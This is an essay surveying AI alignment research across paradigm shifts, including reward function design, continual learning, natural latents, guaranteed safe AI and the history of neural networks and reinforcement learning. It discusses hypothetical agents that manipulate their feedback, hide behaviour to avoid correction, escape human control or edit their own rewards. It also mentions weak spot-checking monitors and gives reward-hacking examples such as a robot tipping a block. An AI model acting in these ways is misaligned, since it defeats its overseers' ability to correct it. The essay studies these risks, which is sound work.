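Byrnes calls their analysis "cursory and flawed", though he gives them credit for having a proposal at all. His main worry is that a capable agent would try to control the feedback people give it. In *Reward Function Design*, he illustrates the general problem with an agent that is rewarded for positive feedback and could get it by kidnapping the families of the people who give it. Adjusting the reward afterwards works only if the agent allows it, and an agent that wants to keep its current goals has a reason to hide any behaviour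 that would prompt a correction.

Silver and Sutton's method would probably work for ordinary faults. Byrnes himself expects developers to notice flagrant lying and train it out, as they usually do with problems. They disagree about agents capable enough to deceive the people correcting them, and "The Era of Experience" offers no specific remedy for that case.

### Whether a good reward would be enough

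Even a well-designed reward function might not give an agent the intended goals. The agents Byrnes has in mind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate can be wrong about plans the agent has never tried. Many people, for example, refuse an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some take medicine that blocks the reward. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that such behavior is admirable in a person but worrying in an AI, because an agent that edits its own reward function becomes very hard to predict.

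*Foom & Doom 2* argues that the problem is narrower than many researchers assume. An agent that keeps learning gets a real reward soon after each new action and improves its estimate. The exceptions, it argues, are actions that cannot be undone and options that the agent deliberately avoids trying. But escaping from human control cannot be undone, so the narrower problem still includes the most important case.

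Copying human drives raises further doubts, several of which Byrnes discusses in his 2026 notes. The AI might extend its sympathy too narrowly and ignore people, or too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human honesty might also depend on some chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence would hardly face. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. People can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, who won't catch them in a lie, but people with unchecked power often go wrong.

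A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* raised a different difficulty, which is that an AI that merely dislikes committing murder might build a successor without that dislike, just as someone disgusted by insects is happy for another person to pick them up. The commenter contrasted this with an AI that wants people to flourish, which would build successors that want the same. Byrnes suggested that a sense of responsibility might carry over to an agent's successors, but he was not sure.

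### A nearer and milder change

The successor could be less exotic than a reconstructed cortex. The forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025) pointed to small networks that keep updating their weights as they run, or that work on an input repeatedly before answering. Its preferred example was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from a small company called Sapient. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model reportedly beat OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high on a set of visual puzzles. The post gave about a 75% chance that someone would release a model of this kind before February 2026 that matched GPT-4 at language with at most a tenth of its parameters.

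Commenters were sceptical, and a prediction market on the question stood at 12% and later fell to 9%. The network had shown no ability with language. One commenter compared it to AlphaZero, which had a similar number of parameters and also excelled at the one task it was trained on. Another read the code and thought the developers had probably trained it on the evaluation puzzles as well. No network of this kind has since displaced the transformer.

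The post is more useful for raising the question of what it would mean for a model to be aligned if its weights never stopped changing. Developers now test a model and then release it in a fixed form. Byrnes argues that an AI that learned continually could start with good intentions and effectively become a different AI as it ran. It would also be harder to supervise. Suppose an AI has spent six months building a company, and a weaker but trusted AI checks one in every thousand of its decisions. The weaker AI can't judge a decision without knowing what the other has learned in those six months, so checking one may take almost as much work as redoing the whole project. Developers could face this problem well before anyone builds a brain-like AGI if they add continual learning to language models.

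### The risk of preparing for the wrong successor

Byrnes's programme prepares for a fairly specific future. His 2026 notes assume that someone has discovered the cortex's method, that training needs very little computing power, that other groups will catch up within a year or two, and that the rest of the world looks much as it does today. Greenblatt doubts the first assumption, writing that even a successor very different from a language model would probably not be brain-like AGI.

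The general study of reward functions is a safer hedge than the neuroscience, although Byrnes hopes to find an answer in the neuroscience. The difference between punishing lies and punishing detected lies matters for any agent that learns mainly from reward, whereas the details of the hypothalamus matter only if programmers build something with a similar structure.

### Byrnes's response to progress in 2026

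Language models improved a great deal after Byrnes wrote his two posts. In early 2026 he said on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, that he supposed he would have been surprised by how much they could do, though he had never held a strong view about it. He had not yet installed one of the new coding agents, and said he probably knew less than Shapira about recent capabilities. He still expected a new paradigm, and said that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

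Shapira replied that this barrier no longer seemed very useful, since models could already write almost any program. AI's new results in mathematics have made the barrier even harder to locate. Byrnes answers that mathematicians can usually follow these results with concepts they already have, whereas number theory took about 200 years of new concepts to build. He may be right that the two achievements differ in kind, but this distinction makes his claim hard to test, because he can count each new result as one more small step.

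Byrnes also argued in August 2026 that imitation was still the main source of language models' abilities. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of training. If reinforcement learning had transformed language models as thoroughly, he reasoned, people could no longer follow their chains of thought. People still can, which is some evidence against a complete transformation, but a model could change a good deal internally and still write its reasoning in familiar words.

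When Shapira suggested that language models might destroy the world without any new ideas, Byrnes said that people who believe this should work on language model safety. He also expects that if language models reach superintelligence, they will do so through much more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would weaken the human habits that make today's models fairly safe. Reward function design would then be urgent for language models too. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that it already is, because developers now train models with rewards that another model derives from a written set of principles, but hardly anyone studies how a different reward would change the result.

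## The case for research that does not depend on any paradigm

Byrnes's programme is useful mainly if the successor to language models works somewhat like a brain. Other researchers look for results that hold for any capable AI, so that their work stays useful whichever method developers choose.

### Gauthier's paradigmatic gap

In 2018, the machine learning researcher Jon Gauthier illustrated the underlying worry with the history of city transport. New York in the 1890s had more than 100,000 working horses, and their dung and carcasses threatened public health. A sensible engineer would have worked on removing the waste. Then cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the 1890s could have prepared for. Some dangers carried over, such as people being run over, but stop lights and airbags did not come from methods for restraining runaway horses.

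Gauthier feared a similar "paradigmatic gap" in AI safety. He listed basic assumptions of machine learning, such as that developers train a system before deploying it and that the system learns by following gradients. He expected most of these assumptions to be obsolete within decades. He argued that if safety researchers think an assumption might fail, their research should work whether or not it does. More generally, he argued that bets on safety work should reflect how strong the current paradigm is.

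Eight years later, both assumptions still describe nearly all leading models. Gauthier also suggested that the problem of specifying rewards might disappear with the paradigm. Instead, it has grown as reinforcement learning on language models has become more common. He was talking about decades, so it is too early to say he was wrong, but anyone who avoided these assumptions in 2018 has so far gained little from doing so.

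### Principles that survive a change of theory

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested looking instead for principles about AI that are simple and general enough to carry over to a new paradigm and help researchers find it. His model was Emmy Noether's theorem of 1918, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics and helped physicists find the new theory.

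He argued against skipping straight to the next paradigm because nobody knows enough yet to guess what it will be, and the principles that survive a change of paradigm would narrow the search. He also argued against ignoring it, since he expected it within five years, based on the moves from image classifiers to image generators to transformers in the previous ten years. All of these were neural networks trained by backpropagation, so he was counting much smaller changes than the replacement of language models.

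Wentworth relies mostly on instinct to recognise a lasting principle, with simplicity and generality as the main signs. These signs can mislead. Galilean relativity, his own example of an assumption that physicists had to abandon, was also simple and general.

### The road trip, and the dispute over it

In *So you want to make marginal progress*, Wentworth tells a story about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. Alice works on the main question of which highway to take. Meanwhile, one friend plans a route along the coast and another finds a petrol station there, but their work is useless once Alice picks an inland highway. Another friend buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. Another notices that only a couple of passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles, and works out how to reach the hotel from each. This is useful because almost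 any route has to use one of the passes.

Wentworth concludes that a small contribution to an unsolved problem will most likely be "completely worthless" unless it fits whatever solves the main difficulty.

Greenblatt disagreed in the comments. He wrote that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily, and that paradigm shifts don't often wipe out those improvements. It isn't obvious to him that a shift will do this in AI safety before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Wentworth thought it "extremely obvious" that a shift would invalidate much safety work at some point before superintelligence. He argued that even if AI systems were doing most of the research by then, people would still have to judge whether it would survive the shift. Otherwise they might accept work that looks good but fails on the systems that matter.

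Greenblatt replied that people could judge an AI's reliability in other ways before handing over to it. He also questioned whether the shift has to come first, because developers could stay with deep learning so that existing safety tools still applied, even if something else were more competitive. He thought careful use of current methods might bring the risk from handing over to superintelligence down to about 25%, or considerably lower. Wentworth granted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely to happen and wasn't sure it would work.

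Safety researchers can't decide on their own that AI development will stay with deep learning. A company that turned down a cheaper, more capable method would need its rivals to do the same. Still, developers could choose to stay with deep learning, so a paradigm shift before superintelligence is not certain.

In another exchange in the comments, a commenter asked why someone who thinks there is a 65% chance that Alice will pick a particular highway shouldn't plan for that one. Wentworth agreed, but he was worried about cases where nobody knows the options. DeepMind's safety team believes it knows the most likely route. If it is right, its narrower work is reasonable by Wentworth's own account.

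### A theorem about shared concepts

Agent foundations is the most direct attempt at research of this kind. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) describes Wentworth's version, which covers agency in bacteria and financial markets as well as in AI. One problem it addresses is that a future AI might think in concepts quite unlike ours, in which case people could not tell it what they wanted or understand what it knew.

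Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each uses concepts that fully explain how the two parts are related. A concept Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
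- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. A measurement of any small region gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one region provides almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

The theorem is that the first agent's concept, Λ, can always be computed from the second agent's if and only if Λ is a natural latent. The second agent's concept must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ because of the redundancy condition. Conversely, the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its concept, so a concept that always translates must be recoverable from each of them alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is also approximate.

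The proof does not depend on the agents' architecture, because it concerns only what they predict and how their concepts relate to the world. It would apply equally to a transformer, an evolved program or a person. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether their concepts are likely to survive into paradigms nobody has thought of yet.

This result is far from enough to align an AI. Natural latents don't always exist, and the paper's examples, such as temperature and the bias of a die, are much simpler than harm or honesty. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone would still have to find the concept inside a particular system, and that work would probably depend on the architecture.

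### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour must encode a model of its surroundings, however developers trained or built the agent.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action has a certain result. Suppose an agent with failure rate δ achieves goals of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, if an agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent, and an action has a 50% chance of working, the observer can estimate that chance to within 10 percentage points.

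The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, a robot might have to commit at the start to having a button open a door either at most 30 times in 100 presses or more than 30 times. Raising the threshold of 30 until the robot switches its choice shows how often it expects the button to work.

The theorem assumes an environment that is finite, unchanging and fully visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly visible environments and to less general agents. The result doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the immediate effect of their next action. It also allows a capable agent to be badly wrong about rare events, which are often what safety researchers most want to know about. Finally, it assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. An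 agent with hidden goals could make choices that misrepresent what it knows.

### Safety by formal guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system is safe instead of relying on tests. Such a guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Behavioural tests are just as general, but they can miss problems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

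The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and it has to cover every effect that matters for safety. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller. For an economy they would probably need machine learning, and learned models are prone to making wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. People are especially hard to predict, so the proposal is to describe a range of things a person might do and require the proof to hold for all of them. Small errors also add up. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a safety guarantee over n steps holds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that falls to 37% after a thousand steps.

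The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Writing one is fairly easy for a DNA synthesiser that must never make certain pathogens, but much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the user and the world. If the specification used a simpler measure of harm, a powerful system could exploit it, just as language models can exploit a reward model.

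The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally it produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure. Finding such proofs takes scarce expertise even for simple software, but AI can do much of the searching. A program of a few hundred lines can then check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

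Translating a program from C to Rust shows how the parts fit together. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. If the verifier accepts the result, it doesn't matter what kind of AI wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach is neutral about the kind of AI used.

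The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Proponents reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports the second reply, at least in simplified environments. But people would need a model that they could inspect and that covered rare disasters, and the theorem does not guarantee either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction and acknowledges that they remain hard to build.

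### What became of Britain's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in 2024 through a programme that now has £59 million. The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs first.

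Language models improved faster than he had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI for the job because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for guaranteed AI in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says progress had disproved one of the programme's founding hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

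Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now runs the programme. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, and there is a good argument for the new work. AI now writes software much faster than people can check it. An earlier American military programme showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. A verified firewall would also be useful whatever kind of AI attacked it.

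But this hedge differs from the original one, because secure software limits what a badly aligned successor could do but doesn't make it any better aligned. The guarantees may not depend on any paradigm, but the plan for producing them partly does, because it relies on today's AI agents to write the proofs. Ammann says it is an open question whether alignment methods will keep working through a change of paradigm, and that this affects how much help the programme can get from AI.

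### The price of generality

Several commenters on *So you want to make marginal progress* thought aiming for generality was a mistake. Computer scientists often make progress on very hard problems by assuming extra structure and solving only the cases that have it. One commenter argued that a solution one-fifth as likely to fit the final answer is still the better choice if its tractability multiplied by its usefulness is more than five times as great. Another pointed out that some work is worth doing even though it might last only a few years, because it delays disaster while others look for a full solution.

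This seems right, and it makes "completely worthless" too strong. Wentworth's best reply comes from his story, in which snacks are general because they have little to do with the route, but the mountain passes are general even though they matter a great deal to it. It is hard to find the equivalent of the passes in alignment, but Byrnes's problem of how to reward honesty might be one.

Theory also gets less corrective feedback than experimental work. Researchers can usually tell when a training method fails, but a theorem can be correct and still be irrelevant to any AI that people build. One commenter added that theorists need findings to generalise from, so beyond some point more theorists would add little.

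Researchers can partly answer this by testing general theories on existing systems. Richens and colleagues ran their method on trained agents and recovered accurate world models even when the agents were much less competent than the theorem assumes. The recovered models also became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theory predicts. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks largely converge on similar internal concepts, as one would expect if natural latents are common. But all of these systems are neural networks, so the evidence is weakest for the unfamiliar kinds of AI that the theories are meant to cover.

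## How neural networks were dismissed and came back

The neural networks behind today's leading models were once a neglected paradigm. Leading AI laboratories and their main funders gave up on them in the late 1960s. Research on them revived in the 1980s but stayed on the margins of AI until about 2012. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) documents the first dismissal in unusual detail, drawing on interviews with many of the people involved.

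### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine, the Mark I Perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. The connections from the sensors were fixed, so the machine could learn only by adjusting the weights between the association units and the outputs. Each output unit added up its weighted inputs and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that the learning procedure would find correct weights after a finite number of corrections if such weights existed.

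For some simple tasks they don't exist. Take a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit switches on only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function AND. Now suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is on. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it requires:

- Neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
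- Only the first on: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on: w₂ > θ
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The middle two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, the sum is also more than θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on, and its weight to the output is −2. The output has a threshold of 0.5, and its weights from the two inputs stay at 1. When one input is on, the output's total is 1, so it switches on. When both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

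Researchers knew all this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used XOR as an example in a review of the field. Hawkins noted that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general method for training those layers. Training was difficult because the right answers were known only for the output units, not for the intermediate ones. In 1962, Rosenblatt included the problem in a list of 15 unsolved ones. He even described a "back-propagating error correction procedure", but had no theory of how well it would work.

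### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT, a centre of symbolic AI. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed machines with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit receives input from only a small part of the image. They imposed this limit because a unit connected to the whole image could do the entire task by itself, and the machine would then not be combining local evidence.

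Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of black squares in an image is odd or even unless at least one association unit takes input from every square. It also proved that determining whether a figure is in one piece requires units whose number of input squares grows without limit as the image grows.

A simplified proof of the second result uses four long figures that differ only at their ends. The original figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. Let s be the machine's score for the original figure, where a score above zero means "connected", and let a and b be the amounts that the left and right changes add. If no unit receives input from both ends, the score after both changes must be s + a + b. Classifying the first three figures correctly requires s ≤ 0, s +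 a > 0 and s + b > 0. But then b is positive, so s + a + b is also positive, and the machine wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, but it arises here in a task that matters for vision.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that testing this judgement was an important research problem.

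Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out this gap in a 1970 review. He wrote that perceptron researchers had always seen the single-layer machine as a first step. He added that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Block was right about what the proofs covered, but he had no trained multilayer network to show that the conjecture was wrong.

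### How the controversy closed

Most of the researchers who might have answered the book had moved to other work before it appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer but, Widrow told Olazaran, "never succeeded". By the mid-1960s the group was applying its single-layer learning rule to antennas instead, and engineers elsewhere used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

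A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran short of money at about the same time and turned to symbolic AI. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members the programming language LISP, then spent up to two years persuading the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, to pay for a robot.

Rosenblatt carried on, but couldn't get money for a large machine. A former official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. But ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. A colleague also blamed a 1970 rule that required military research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

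Sociologists of science say that a controversy has closed when researchers stop treating the question as open. Olazaran found that many people took *Perceptrons* to show that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing, although its proofs covered only single-layer networks. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributed the official reading of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own system for allocating resources.

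Olazaran's approach treats technical superiority as something a controversy decides, so it can't also explain why the controversy ended. His interviews suggest a more mixed explanation. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group left neural network research largely because they couldn't train multilayer networks, a technical problem that more favourable opinion wouldn't have solved. Social closure better explains why very few people later went back to check whether the problem remained.

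### Backpropagation

The method that reopened the question came to wide notice in 1986. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to calculate a hidden unit's share of the network's error:

1. Feed in an example and compute each unit's output, y, layer by layer. Each output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unit's total input rises.
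2. For each output unit, subtract the desired output, d, from y, and multiply the difference by the slope of the unit's response, which is y(1 − y). Call the result the unit's error signal.
3. For each hidden unit, take the error signals of the units it feeds into, multiply each by the weight of the connection, and add them up. Multiply the total by the hidden unit's own slope. Repeat for earlier layers.
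4. Adjust each weight in proportion to the error signal of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit, in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when it should give 0. Its error signal is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds into it through a weight of 2, so the hidden unit's error signal is 0.128 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.064. The signal is positive, so the procedure lowers the weights that helped activate the hidden unit.

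The smooth response is essential. Rosenblatt's units jumped from off to on, so a small change in a weight usually left the output the same and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Widrow later said this was largely why the idea had never occurred to neural network researchers in the 1960s.

In one experiment, a network learned facts about two family trees, such as who Colin's aunts were. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the other four right. Its hidden units came to represent a person's generation and branch of the family, although the inputs gave only a separate code for each name. The training procedure lacked the guarantee that Rosenblatt had proved for one layer. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that it might settle on weights that were not the best available, but reported that this rarely mattered in practice.

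### Why it had not settled matters earlier

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had developed essentially the same method in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. Minsky also remembered the idea, which he had thought impractical because the method learned slowly, could get stuck, and perhaps needed more computing power than anyone could afford.

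Werbos's thesis committee wanted an application other than neural networks, so his 1974 thesis used backpropagation to forecast political trends. He says he proposed applying it to neural networks again in 1981 and was turned down. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently developed similar methods around 1985. Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after his own group had published.

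The 1986 group had a better chance of being heard. It belonged to a larger research programme on "parallel distributed processing", funded by the private System Development Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Physicists were also entering the field, and symbolic AI was having trouble with some kinds of perception and learning. One neural network meeting in 1985 drew 60 people, and another in 1987 drew 1,500. At a 1986 meeting, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from the 1960s, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

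### Papert's reply

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) disputed the usual story that he and Minsky had killed off a promising rival. He admitted to "some hostility" and to thinking that neural networks were wasting research money, but he said their book was mainly trying to find out which tasks a simple network could and couldn't do. By his account, more than half of it was about things perceptrons could do. He thought people read it as a case against neural networks in general because AI researchers tended to look for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, and so treated any limitation as a failure of the whole approach.

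This account fits the text of the book better than the popular story does, but it leaves out how Minsky and Papert talked about the book before the revival. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that there were several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Olazaran notes that by 1988 both men had an interest in playing down their part in the dismissal.

Papert also doubted that better computers had caused the revival. He wrote that the influential demonstrations, which all ran on small machines, could have been done "in 1970 with ease". Minsky, however, told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. If Papert was right, the lack of a known algorithm and of people willing to try it held neural networks back before 1986.

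Papert's main technical objection was that the new networks would probably not scale. One had needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, and nobody had a theory showing that such methods would cope with realistic problems. He and Minsky expected them to "scale very badly". Their doubt was reasonable given the evidence in 1988, but neural networks did scale well, and this turned out to be their most important property.

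### The second dismissal and AlexNet

Neural networks were fashionable again by the early 1990s, but most AI researchers came to prefer other methods. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts that many turned to networks of explicit probabilities, in which each connection represents a meaningful relationship. Speech researchers used statistical models that predicted each word from the ones before. Others favoured support vector machines, which also learn from examples but are guaranteed to find the best solution for the chosen settings in training. The standard AI textbook of 1995 had one chapter on neural networks out of 27.

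This time nobody had an impossibility theorem against neural networks, and they already worked in a few products. In 1996 the company NCR put a system from Bell Labs into its machines for reading handwritten cheques. Many rival methods also learned from data, so the field had accepted the idea of learning, but it doubted that large neural networks were the best way to do it.

Progress in speech recognition was an early sign of the return. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, began a summer project at Microsoft. Within months, he and two graduate students matched the performance of a speech system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

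The most dramatic result came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to classify photographs by which of 1,000 kinds of object they showed. A program had five guesses per photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right. AlexNet, a neural network built by Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Some of the competing programs used specialised methods that researchers had refined for years.

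AlexNet still learned by backpropagation. Its developers had improved the network's design, but they also had about 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics chips made for video games, neither of which had been available in 1986. The AI researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases like this, in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits the available chips.

### Who kept the work alive

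Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, estimate that perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s. Many worked outside AI, in psychology or brain research, and a larger share than before were in Europe. So they could draw on jobs and grants that didn't depend on AI's leaders approving of neural networks.

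Rappa and Debackere also surveyed researchers in 1990. Of the 95 academics who had entered the field before it was respectable, nearly 70% had started as students, at an average age of about 24, compared with 54% of academics who joined later. The early entrants also said they had cared less about funding and the opinions of leading researchers. But the survey covered only people who were still publishing in 1988 and 1989, so it missed those who had tried neural networks and given up. Students may be more willing to take up an unpopular idea, but we can't tell from this survey how many of them wasted their time on it.

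After the second dismissal, much of the work continued in a few university groups led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a network of researchers under Hinton. It took far fewer people to keep the approach alive than to develop it once it had succeeded.

### What a contemporary could have noticed

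Someone in 1970 could have compared the theorems in *Perceptrons* with what people said about them, as Block did, and seen that the dismissal went further than the evidence. They could also have known which algorithm was missing, because several groups had named it as their main obstacle. But nobody could tell whether a solution existed or how long it would take to find. The weakness of the argument against neural networks was a good reason to keep a few people working on them, but not to expect them to succeed.

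The need for more hardware and data was much harder to detect. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that early computers saved money by reusing one small processor, whereas a machine with many artificial neurons working in parallel would have been unaffordable. An engineer could have calculated that cost, but nobody knew how large a network had to be to beat the alternatives. Small experiments gave little indication, and Papert drew the wrong conclusion from the experiments of the 1980s even though he studied them closely.

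Enthusiasm would not have been a reliable guide either. A 1996 survey listed three main approaches to AI: symbolic methods, neural networks and "artificial life", which included evolutionary methods and insect-like robots. Artificial life soon faded as a unified field. A working product would also have been an unreliable guide. Neural networks were already being used to read cheques, but companies had also bought symbolic "expert systems" in large numbers in the 1980s, until the market collapsed.

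## How reinforcement learning, evolutionary and symbolic methods came back

Neural networks came back by replacing the methods that had displaced them. Reinforcement learning, evolutionary methods and symbolic methods have also come back, but mostly inside language models or alongside them.

### Trial and error before language models

In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". It would try actions at random, drop them if pain followed and keep them if pleasure did. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead to choose each move, and after the game he added or removed beads depending on the result.

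Research of this kind then became rare for more than a decade. Many researchers moved to supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answer for each example and the system learns to reduce its error. Some kept using words like "reward" and "punishment", and apparently thought they were still studying trial and error. A reinforcement learning system, by contrast, gets only a score. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Barto compares this to a film-maker looking at a review website, where the rating shows how much critics liked the film but not what would have made it better.

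Harry Klopf, a scientist at a US Air Force laboratory, thought machine learning researchers had turned to pattern recognition and neglected agents. He got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, starting in 1977, on his theory that neurons seek pleasure. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton soon followed as a graduate student. The Air Force required only reports from them, and they spent about five years exploring the theory. Parts of it failed, but Barto and Sutton kept the idea of maximising reward over time. Few researchers cited their papers at first.

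One of their main problems was delayed reward. A player who wins after 40 moves needs to know which moves helped. Sutton's answer, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate V of how good each position is and corrects it as soon as the next position arrives:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current position, s′ is the next one and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, then at 0.9 after the next move. If α is 0.1, the program raises the first estimate to 0.54 without waiting for the game to end. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro combined this method with a neural network to play backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. His program eventually became better than the best human players.

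In the 2010s DeepMind applied reinforcement learning to much larger networks. Its programs learned to play Atari games from the screen, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. These successes made the method famous, but people who tried to use it on other problems were often disappointed. Irpan (2018) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that whenever someone asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

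One of his reasons was that the agents needed so much practice. An improved version of DeepMind's Atari program took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, per game to reach typical human performance, while most people pick up such a game in minutes. Conventional search could also beat DeepMind's original program at Atari if it could try out moves in a copy of the game.

Another reason was that the agents exploited their rewards. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to lift a red block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over instead. In 2017 Salesforce trained a model to summarise news articles, with a reward based on a standard automatic score. The model got the highest score of any the company tried, but its summaries were full of broken sentences, and the company used a different model.

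### LeCun's cake

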